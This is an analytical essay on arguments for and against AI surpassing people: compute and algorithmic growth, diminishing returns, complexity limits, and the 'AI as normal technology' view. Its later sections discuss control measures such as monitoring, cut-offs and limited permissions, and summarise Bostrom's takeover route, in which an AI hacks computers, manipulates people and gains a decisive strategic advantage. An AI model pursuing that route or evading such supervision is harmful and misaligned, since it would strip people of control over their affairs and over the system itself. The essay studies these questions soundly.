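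A programmer in 1994 might not have been able to write Stockfish. Its developers test changes by having rival versions play large numbers of games on volunteers' computers, so developing it took much more compute than running it does. hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks adapt less well to slow hardware, which suggests that old computers had less untapped potential to run them well.

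Neural networks create another kind of overhang. Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer who has just finished training on thousands of chips can use the same chips to run many copies. Even an AI built as soon as the hardware allows might therefore be running as many copies from the start.

### Why slow software would not rule the outcome out

Allen and Greaves argued against a singularity by 2045, but their argument doesn't rule out a later one. Russell guesses that AI needs perhaps another five or ten major conceptual breakthroughs, but not a hundred. He doesn't think anyone can predict when they will come, and compares them with the discovery of how to release nuclear energy. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed that prospect as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next morning, went for a walk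 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Anyone who concludes from slow progress in software that AI will never exceed people must also show that nobody can ever find the necessary software. The brain is evidence that people can find it, because it is a working physical example. Chalmers expects people to be able to copy the brain eventually. His "seat-of-the-pants" timetable allows this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

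The fact that evolution produced human intelligence doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a commentary that Chalmers discusses, point out that intelligence might have evolved only a very few times in the universe, and any beings who wonder about it must live in one of the places where it did. Programs that would make a machine superintelligent could exist and still take researchers thousands of years to find. If software progress is that slow, superintelligence remains possible but isn't guaranteed by any particular date.

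### How much progress has come from software

For recent AI systems, researchers can estimate software's contribution by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. If that compute drops from 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year to 3 × 10^24 the next, efficiency has tripled.

According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a similar rate in more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. But they concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms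 had. A later study by Ho and colleagues (2025) combined results from many benchmarks and put the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. Over ten years, threefold annual growth would multiply efficiency by about 59,000, and sixfold growth by about 60 million.

Such estimates usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 study's results imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To compare, Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform as well. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published evidence suggested that others added less than another tenfold, for a total under a hundredfold.

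Much of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of language model at a range of sizes. LSTMs read text one word at a time, while transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, process many words at once. As compute grew, the transformers' error fell faster, so their advantage grew. Suppose, for illustration, that a transformer needs compute C to reach a certain error and an LSTM needs C^1.2, in units where the two are equal at C = 1. When C is 10^5, the LSTM needs 10 times as much compute. When C is 10^10, it needs 100 times as much. The researchers extrapolated from their experiments to larger models and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

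A laboratory that stuck to small models would have gained much less from that switch. Some of the apparent progress in software therefore depends on using more compute, and if compute stopped growing, measured efficiency would probably rise more slowly too. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the gains mainly to many small improvements. That would make the gains easier to extrapolate than if they came mostly from one design change, because nobody knows when the next such change will come.

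Compute may also limit how quickly researchers find new algorithms, since they have to train models to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula from economics in which researchers and compute cannot easily replace each other. With one choice of numbers, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, because the number of chips available for experiments would stay the same. The result depends heavily on how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which is still disputed.

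### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues combine hardware and software in a single measure, effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. They multiply the yearly growth from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to ten times a year and warn that each factor is uncertain. The table shows what the factors would amount to if they lasted ten years.

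| Source of growth | Growth each year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Higher spending | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| All three together | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |
| All three, if algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 33 trillion times |

Better chips, which the original hardware argument relied on, contribute least to growth in effective compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the contributions add up, better algorithms supply 45% of that growth, higher spending 38% and better chips 17%. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, their share is 58%. So whether software contributes more than hardware, counting both spending and chips, depends on which estimate of algorithmic efficiency is right. The calculation treats the factors as independent, but if Gundlach and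 colleagues are right, slower growth in spending would also reduce the gain from algorithms.

Progress in software also makes an early singularity less gradual than Sandberg expected. He assumed that after the first human-level AI, an intelligence explosion would at first grow only about as fast as Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the compute cost of running a given AI at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A project that could afford one copy of a human-level AI could afford 1,024 copies five years later on the same budget. If hardware doubled every two years and software didn't improve, the project would need 20 years to reach that number.

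An average rate of improvement is a poor guide to problems that are out of reach until someone finds a better method. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search, in which a program tries every possibility, fails outside toy problems unless the search improves. If a plan has 100 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^100 possible plans, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Russell's remark about a machine the size of the universe is therefore close to literally true. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the search doesn't improve, the program can handle plans one step longer each year.

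If someone finds a way to rule out all but two of the options at each step, 2^100 plans remain, or about 10^30. The largest training runs have already used more than 10^26 operations. If checking a plan took only one operation, about four years of tenfold annual growth would make it possible to check every remaining plan. The better method cuts the work by a factor of about 10^70, while threefold yearly gains in efficiency would take nearly 150 years to do the same.

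## The case that exponential growth buys only linear gains

Chips, spending and algorithms could all keep improving exponentially while AI itself improves much more slowly. Thorstad makes a similar argument against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. This is one of his five reasons for doubting such growth, which also include bottlenecks and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

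The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which hardly anyone believes. Thorstad asks those who do believe it to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person should have godlike powers. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

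The transistor count is weak evidence by itself. Even "ten times more intelligent" is hard to define, because nobody has found a unit of intelligence or a zero to count from, so it means little that "33 million times more intelligent" sounds absurd. An online essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares the problem to temperature in Celsius, where 2° is not twice as hot as 1°. Thorstad has better evidence from particular tasks, where people can measure how much performance has improved.

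### Five fields measured against compute

Most of that evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in computing power.

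| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real shape, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
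| Oil (BP only) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Between 1957 and 2019, the compute that chess programs used grew by about 38% a year, while their Elo ratings rose by about 38 points a year. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a player with a 100-point lead should take 64% of the points. In weather forecasting, the average error in temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the US weather agency's computing power grew by about 50% a year.

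Returns diminish in these fields because each further improvement multiplies the compute required. With ten possible moves each turn, a chess program needs ten times the compute for every extra move it looks ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times the compute.

The evidence is uneven, though. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could estimate the compute for only five models. They dropped three of the four oil companies they had planned to study because the data were too sparse or unreliable. The figure for BP also leaves out a decline of 14 percentage points a year, which they attribute to the easiest wells being drilled first. The BP trend can't hold for long either, because a success rate that rose by 43 points three times would exceed 100%.

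A correlation between computing power and performance doesn't show that one causes the other, because any two things that rise for decades will be correlated. As a stricter test, Thompson and colleagues checked whether changes in compute from one data point to the next were associated with changes in performance. The relationship held up well in Go, at 209 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. In chess the gain fell to 93 points, and compute accounted for only 3% of the variation. In weather forecasting, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear effect. Thompson and colleagues reply that programmers need time to make use of new hardware, and that engineers have tested the effect directly. Forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Deep Blue's designers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed added 200 Elo points.

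Better algorithms arrived at the same time as faster computers, so the slopes probably include some gains from software. In a cleaner test on protein folding, Rosetta@home researchers gave the same program more computing power. Their coefficients imply a gain of less than one point out of 100 for each tenfold increase (the accompanying text gives 3% to 8%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). If the coefficients are right, most of the 6.7 points came from better methods. That would support Thorstad's argument, because hardware alone would add even less than the table suggests.

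But the results are less clearly linear than Thorstad's summary suggests. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which performance is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power. The powers were small, between 0.02 and 0.11, and the curves fitted about as well as the logarithmic ones. The difference matters over the long run because, if compute grows exponentially, a logarithmic relationship gives linear progress, whereas a power law gives exponential progress, though much slower than the growth in compute. With a power of 0.05 and compute growing fourfold a year, performance would grow by about 7% a year.

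Linear progress was enough for chess and Go programs to overtake the best human players, even though each improvement took far more compute than the last. The chess program of 1957 played like a novice. By 2021 the best program, Stockfish 13, had a rating of 3547, which is 665 points above the highest that any human has reached. AlphaGo Zero's rating in Go was 5135, compared with about 3800 for the human champion.

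### What different kinds of returns would mean

If compute grows fourfold a year for ten years, it increases by a factor of 4^10, or 2^20, which is about a million. The resulting gain in capability depends on how capability is related to compute.

With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to a performance score, say 100 points. A millionfold increase over ten years is six tenfold increases, so the score rises by 600 points, or 60 a year.

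Under a power law, error might be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. If compute doubles 20 times in ten years, the error falls to (2^20)^−0.05 = 2^−1, or half of what it was. Researchers have found power laws of this kind in language models.

When the number of steps grows exponentially with problem size, solving a problem of size n might take 2^n steps. A millionfold increase in compute adds 20 to n, so a program that could handle problems of size 50 can now handle size 70. This is the logarithmic case again, because n is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps.

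If returns saturate, progress approaches a ceiling. For example, each tenfold increase in computing power might close half the remaining distance to a ceiling 300 points above the starting score.

| Returns | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 602 points higher | 1,204 points higher | None |
| Power law | Error falls to a half | Error falls to a quarter | Error approaches zero |
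| Exponential cost | n is 20 larger | n is 40 larger | None |
| Saturating | 295 points higher | 299.9 points higher | 300 points higher |

In the logarithmic case, the score never stops rising, so it eventually passes every fixed level. If human understanding were 3,000 points above today's systems, AI would reach it in about 50 years. Thorstad's argument, if it is right, rules out the accelerating growth he criticises, but the argument from hardware growth only requires capability to keep rising without limit.

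In an earlier post for Princeton CITP, Felten shows how little intelligence might accelerate even when machines design better machines. He supposes that intelligence grows at a speed proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T, it would then have grown roughly like T log T, which is only a little faster than a straight line. Intelligence would not explode, but it would keep growing without an upper limit.

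Logarithmic returns do make the argument depend heavily on continued exponential growth in compute. If compute doubled every two years instead of growing fourfold a year, the 3,000 points would take about 200 years. If each year added only as much compute as developers have today, the first 100 points would take nine years, the next 100 would take 90, and 600 points would take about a million years. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem in terms of money. As long as chips keep getting cheaper, ten times the compute costs less than ten times as much. If chips stop getting cheaper, each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the one before, and few customers will pay for many such increases.

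So logarithmic returns would only delay the outcome the argument predicts, while saturation or an end to compute growth would make the argument fail. Early results are a poor guide to which kind of returns a system has. In the example, the saturating system gains 225 points from its first two tenfold increases in compute and the logarithmic one gains 200, so someone who saw only those results would probably expect the wrong system to end up ahead.

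Chess skill has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten imagines a player who makes an imperfect move about once every two games. Even against a perfect opponent, she would draw the half of her games without a mistake, and so score at least a quarter of the points. That puts her within about 200 Elo points of perfection. Felten cites research by Ken Regan suggesting that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. The program AlphaZero was already at about 3500, and he expected progress to level off within a few years. The best programs now draw with each other so often that tournament organisers start their games from unbalanced positions.

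Perfect play in chess is roughly 700 points above the best human rating, so the ceiling was too high to keep programs below the human level. A ceiling blocks the argument from hardware growth only if it is low enough. People who expect saturation to keep AI within human understanding therefore need reasons to think both that a ceiling exists and that it is near the human level.

Test scores can also level off while the ability they measure keeps growing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that AI research has diminishing returns because annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, whatever was happening to the models' abilities. Halving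 a model's errors adds 20 points if it starts at 60%, but only two if it starts at 96%.

### Linear on which scale?

Whether progress in chess is linear depends on how one measures it. The Elo formula gives player A's expected share of the points against player B as

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Every 400 points of Elo lead multiplies a player's odds by 10, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, an 800-point lead means 100 to 1, and a 1,200-point lead means 1,000 to 1. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, ten times the compute multiplies a chess program's odds against a given opponent by about four, and the average program's odds doubled about every three years. The same improvement was therefore linear in Elo points and exponential in odds.

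Felten acknowledges that changing the scale can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, and he thinks one should use the most natural scale. For chess he chooses Elo, because chess officials adopted it to rate human players long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of players are each 200 points wide. That is a good reason to describe a club player's progress in Elo points, but a weaker reason to use them for what happens to people who have to compete with a machine, because those people care about their odds of winning.

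Odds also have problems as a measure of ability. The best chess programs would practically never lose to a person, so their odds of winning approach infinity. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* observes, few people would conclude that the programs are infinitely better at chess. Most work isn't a contest, either. A forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate may be worth a lot to an electricity company, but expressing the improvement as odds doesn't make the forecast any more accurate.

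Thorstad anticipates the complaint that scores in chess or weather forecasting are poor measures of intelligence. He challenges critics to name a better measure that has consistently grown exponentially, and says that nobody has. The best candidate today is the "time horizon" of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to METR, time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. They reached 293 minutes with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes with its successor, Opus 4.6.

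In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed the point where it begins to slow. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and as the saturating example shows, it is hard to tell from the early part of a curve where it will end. But a jump in time horizon from 293 to 719 minutes between successive models doesn't look like a slowdown, even allowing for the large uncertainty in the longest horizons.

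The more serious objection to time horizons is that they aren't proportional to capability. If they were, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because people take disproportionately longer over tasks as they get harder for them. A mathematics student might solve in an afternoon a problem that would take most people weeks with the textbooks, but that doesn't make the student dozens of times more intelligent. On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon doubles with each extra 6% or so of the tasks it completes. The share of tasks completed has therefore risen roughly linearly, though faster since 2024.

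Thorstad's challenge therefore has an answer only for people who accept minutes as the right unit. Neither he nor his opponents can show whether intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially without choosing a scale. This is a bigger problem for the singularity hypothesis, which makes a claim about the speed of growth, than for Thorstad, who only has to show that the claim lacks support.

The argument from hardware growth depends less on the choice of scale, because its conclusion is that AI will pass a certain level. Changing the scale can make progress toward that level look gradual or sudden, but a program that beats the best human does so whether its strength is measured in Elo points or in odds.

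OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that returns are logarithmic but is still optimistic. In *Three Observations*, he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* quotes his claim that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If both claims are true, slow gains in intelligence could still justify enormous spending. But Altman gives no unit for intelligence, so the first claim is hard to test, and he has an interest in investors believing the second.

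### The objection from computational complexity

Some critics think diminishing returns follow from mathematics. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger, and the writer Ramez Naam applies it to AI. He notes that computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since the 1950s, but chemists still find it hard to calculate how molecules behave because the work grows so steeply with the molecule's size. He thinks designing a mind is probably similar.

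Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much design work, which is enough to design a mind about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. The new AI would be only about 70% as intelligent as its designer, so self-improvement would stall.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern replies that the designer could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam's calculation also holds the amount of computing fixed. With more compute or more time, the AI could do the extra computation the next improvement requires, and the square law doesn't limit how much it could improve.

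Gwern also lists the assumptions that the complexity objection depends on. Most problems an intelligent agent faces would have to be of the very hard kind. The best agent would have to be able to solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that slight advantage would have to bring only slight rewards, even over time. The combined effects of many AIs would also have to be small. Gwern doubts nearly all of these assumptions.

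Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while people mostly need good solutions to ordinary ones. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, the work grows so fast that the problem is impractical to solve for even a modest number of cities. Yet researchers have found the exact solution for one set of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Go is also very hard in the same technical sense, but programs play it better than the best human players.

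Some problems require an exact answer. A nearly correct guess at a secret key is useless, and if the key is long enough, even a superintelligence couldn't find it by trying every possibility. Gwern replies that a capable agent changes the problem. For example, the US National Security Agency has often got around strong encryption by stealing keys or tampering with computers in the post.

Gwern also argues that two agents facing the same steep curve can perform very differently if one has faster hardware and better code. How much this helps depends on the curve. A machine that is a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times larger if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, as in Naam's example, but only 20 units larger if the work doubles with every unit of size. The argument therefore works well against Naam's square law but much less well against truly exponential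 problems, which Naam thinks intelligence might also resemble.

Small advantages can also add up. In 2016 the best chess program was Komodo, with a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo about 94% of the points in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. By Thompson and colleagues' estimate, a lead of that size corresponds to about a hundredfold increase in compute. Gwern makes a similar point about brains. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and may not be 113 times more intelligent on any sensible measure, but the difference has been enough for people to dominate the planet.

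Most of the examples in Gwern's essay are competitive, and in a competition a narrow lead can win everything. In chemistry, by contrast, a slightly better simulation of a molecule may be only slightly more useful. The essay shows that complexity theory doesn't stop AI from becoming far more capable than people, but not how much more capable AI will become.

The objection's last assumption, about many AIs together, matters because developers can use compute to run more copies of an AI as well as to build a better one. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, thinks the best arguments for a singularity rely on these extra copies and don't need a measure of intelligence. If the price of a year's worth of research falls fast enough, the total amount of research could grow explosively even if each doubling of intelligence were harder than the last.

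*Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, replies to critics such as Thorstad. Its readers argued about whether copies are worth that much. One objected that each human researcher brings different ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI are identical. Davidson's co-author answered that the copies would work on different tasks and could learn different things, as human engineers do. The objector agreed that a few copies of a talented engineer would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by copies would have all of that engineer's blind spots. The objector also doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good. In the earlier example, the millionfold increase in compute that adds about 600 points to one system's score could instead run a million copies of the old system.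 Thompson and colleagues scored each program on its own, so their figures don't cover that second use.

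## The case that greater ability does not mean greater power

A million copies of a capable AI could work on a million problems at once, but nothing outside the computers would change until someone used their answers or let them act. Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of AI on this gap between ability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in control throughout.

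Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). A long causal chain separates a more capable AI from its effects on society, and benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its design. For example, more capable hospital software doesn't change the hospital's rules about who may prescribe drugs.

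If they are right, the sixth premise of the hardware argument, that capability gives power, could be false even if the first five are true. They also have doubts about the earlier premises. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and think there are few real tasks on which a machine could beat people as thoroughly as it does at chess. But their prediction of slow effects doesn't depend on capability levelling off. They rejected readers' suggestions that the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 supported their view, and said that a breakthrough the next day would not have counted against it either.

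### From a method to wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor that writes programs on request. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use the product. Diffusion is the slower change in working habits, organisations and laws that lets a whole economy benefit. In the code editor example, Narayanan places people who make simple apps for themselves at the adoption stage and software tailored to each user at the diffusion stage.

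Factory owners who switched from steam to electricity at first put one large electric motor where the steam engine had stood, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

A method can look finished long before a product based on it works. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human in history after playing against itself for about three hours. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because engineers learn what is wrong with one version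 only by putting it on real roads. Nobody foresaw, for instance, that Waymo's driverless taxis would crowd into a car park at night and honk at one another.

AI adoption looks faster when measured by users than by hours of use. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, though the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did, and that hours of use matter more than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer,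 fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

These figures are compatible. A developer can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has made diffusion slightly faster. But what people do with it depends on how quickly they, their employers and their governments change their habits. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

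### Why people might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They list several ways to limit what a system can do, including constant monitoring, automatic cut-offs, simpler and more trusted AIs that monitor complex ones, and permissions no wider than the job requires. For example, a bank could let an AI read every account but require a person to approve each payment, so that even if the AI could plan a theft, it would have no way to carry it out.

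They think this kind of control is possible without alignment (making an AI's aims match those of its makers), and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also expect businesses to want it, because an uncontrollable system makes expensive mistakes.

But supervision takes time, and businesses use AI partly to save time. One example is the program translation that Genewein and colleagues count among AI's recent successes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude while it worked through about 535,000 lines in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day, one person would need 134 days just to read that much code. The engineer could still test the new program and compare it with the old one. This gives people real control, though less than approving each step would, and it works best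 when there is something to compare the result with.

According to *Lab vs. Life*, the view depends on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI even when letting it run alone would be quicker or cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is partly a recommendation, which people may not follow.

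### How ability could turn into power

People who think greater ability leads to greater power usually point to human history. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. There are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends mostly on what people do with their forests. Humans gained this power without anyone's permission, by working out how to make tools, plan and cooperate.

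Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. People today control their surroundings far better than their distant ancestors did, although they are almost genetically identical to them. For most of the past 300,000 years, people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. Their descendants became powerful by accumulating knowledge, tools and institutions over a very long time.

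That is a good objection to treating intelligence as power, but an AI would not have to start where those ancestors did, because it can learn from much of what people have written down. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies of an AI can also share their experiences and, if the copies are similar enough, the changes that learning makes to their networks. They think it plausible that a superintelligence's culture would eventually evolve much faster than human culture. An AI would still lack whatever people have not written down, such as trade secrets and the informal ways an office works. It would also need people to give it access to property, money and legal rights, unless it could get them by fraud or force.

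In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how an AI might turn ability into power. He lists six abilities especially useful to an AI seeking power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Each can get the AI something it lacks. For example, it can hack into computers, buy equipment and labour, and manipulate people into helping it. An AI that is very good at improving itself can acquire the other five abilities. If its lead over everyone else becomes large enough to let it dominate the world, it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

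Each step in this account is plausible, since human criminals already take most of them. Whether one AI could take them all depends on how strong its opposition is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI also make people more capable, because people use AI as a tool, so the AI would face defenders with AI of their own. This helps only if people remain in charge of the defending systems, and if a person with an AI can roughly match a better AI working alone. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point where adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to how well a system performs. Past that point, people could still decide what the defending AI was for, but their help would barely improve its defense.

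Social manipulation is an important step in Bostrom's account, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. That is consistent with the prediction, but a system no more persuasive than a good salesman could hold a million conversations at once.

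The number of AIs and their speed may therefore matter more than their brilliance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists at the International Monetary Fund's 2026 meeting to expect rapid change (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He said he was one human being who had needed almost 40 years to build the experience for the speech. An AI with the same experience could be in every finance ministry the day after its release.

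A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives an example of power without superintelligence. Employers who turned away qualified women and minority applicants used to do it one at a time, with a person deciding each case. A biased program can turn them away at every company that uses it. The program has no plan and isn't especially clever, but it has power in the sense that it can change the world, and people gave it that power by installing it.

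Competition may encourage organisations to give AI more control. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that small start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies willing to ignore the rules could adopt AI first and then outcompete more careful competitors. AI could then spread without old organisations having to change, because new ones would replace them. How fast this could happen depends on the industry. A new software company can find customers abroad within weeks, while a new hospital needs a building, doctors and a licence.

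### Limits that no intelligence removes

Some obstacles to an AI's power are laws of nature. Genewein and colleagues, who describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", list the main ones.

The first group of limits comes from fundamental physics. No signal travels faster than light, and every computation that erases information uses some energy. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have to wait the equivalent of more than 18 hours for a one-way message over that distance. A very fast AI spread across the world would therefore have trouble acting as a single mind.

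Experiments also take time when they involve systems that nobody can simulate accurately enough. Genewein and colleagues give the weather, living things, economies and societies as examples. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for design and eight for testing in patients. If AI made the design instantaneous, development would still take eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the time goes on steps that AI can't speed up, the whole process can become at most 1/s times as fast, however intelligent the AI is.

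Laws and customs set part of s, and people can change them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises people who point to clinical trials and stop there. It asks whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. But no regulator can remove the time it takes to see whether a drug helps or harms patients.

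Moving matter also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be made with a finite amount of energy. Mathematics sets limits beyond the large amount of computation that exact solutions require. For example, no program can determine for every possible program whether that program will ever finish running.

The last limit is ignorance. An AI can reason only from what it knows, and every measurement has some error. In some systems the error stays small, but in chaotic systems it grows exponentially, which limits how far ahead an AI can forecast.

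The weather is chaotic. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast starts with an error of 0.05°C, that the error doubles every day and a half, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 5°C. The error must grow a hundredfold to spoil the forecast, which takes

1.5 × log₂(100) ≈ 10 days

With instruments ten times as accurate, the error would have to grow a thousandfold, which takes 15 days. Each further tenfold gain in accuracy adds five days.

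| Gain in accuracy | Starting error | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05°C | 10 days |
| 10 times | 0.005°C | 15 days |
| 100 times | 0.0005°C | 20 days |
| 1 million times | 0.00000005°C | 40 days |
| 10^18 times | 5 × 10^−20 °C | 100 days |

If weather measurements became ten times more accurate every ten years, forecasts would reach half a day further ahead each year. A superintelligence could write better weather models and decide where instruments should go, but somebody would have to build and install them. Eventually, further gains would require measuring the air more finely than the random motion of its molecules allows.

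The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger ones. Each reduction in the initial error would then extend the forecast by less time than the one before, up to a limit. In his model, that limit was about an hour for individual clouds and a few weeks for the largest weather patterns, however small the initial error.

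Narayanan and Kapoor think human affairs have a similar "irreducible error" and people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained forecasters at predicting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected that there was no reason for evolution to make people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant people with training, data and computers, whose ability is well above what evolution gave them. Both points are fair, but neither shows how much forecasts could still improve. That is harder to estimate for elections than for weather, because meteorologists can use the equations for moving air to work out how fast errors grow, and nobody has such equations for elections.

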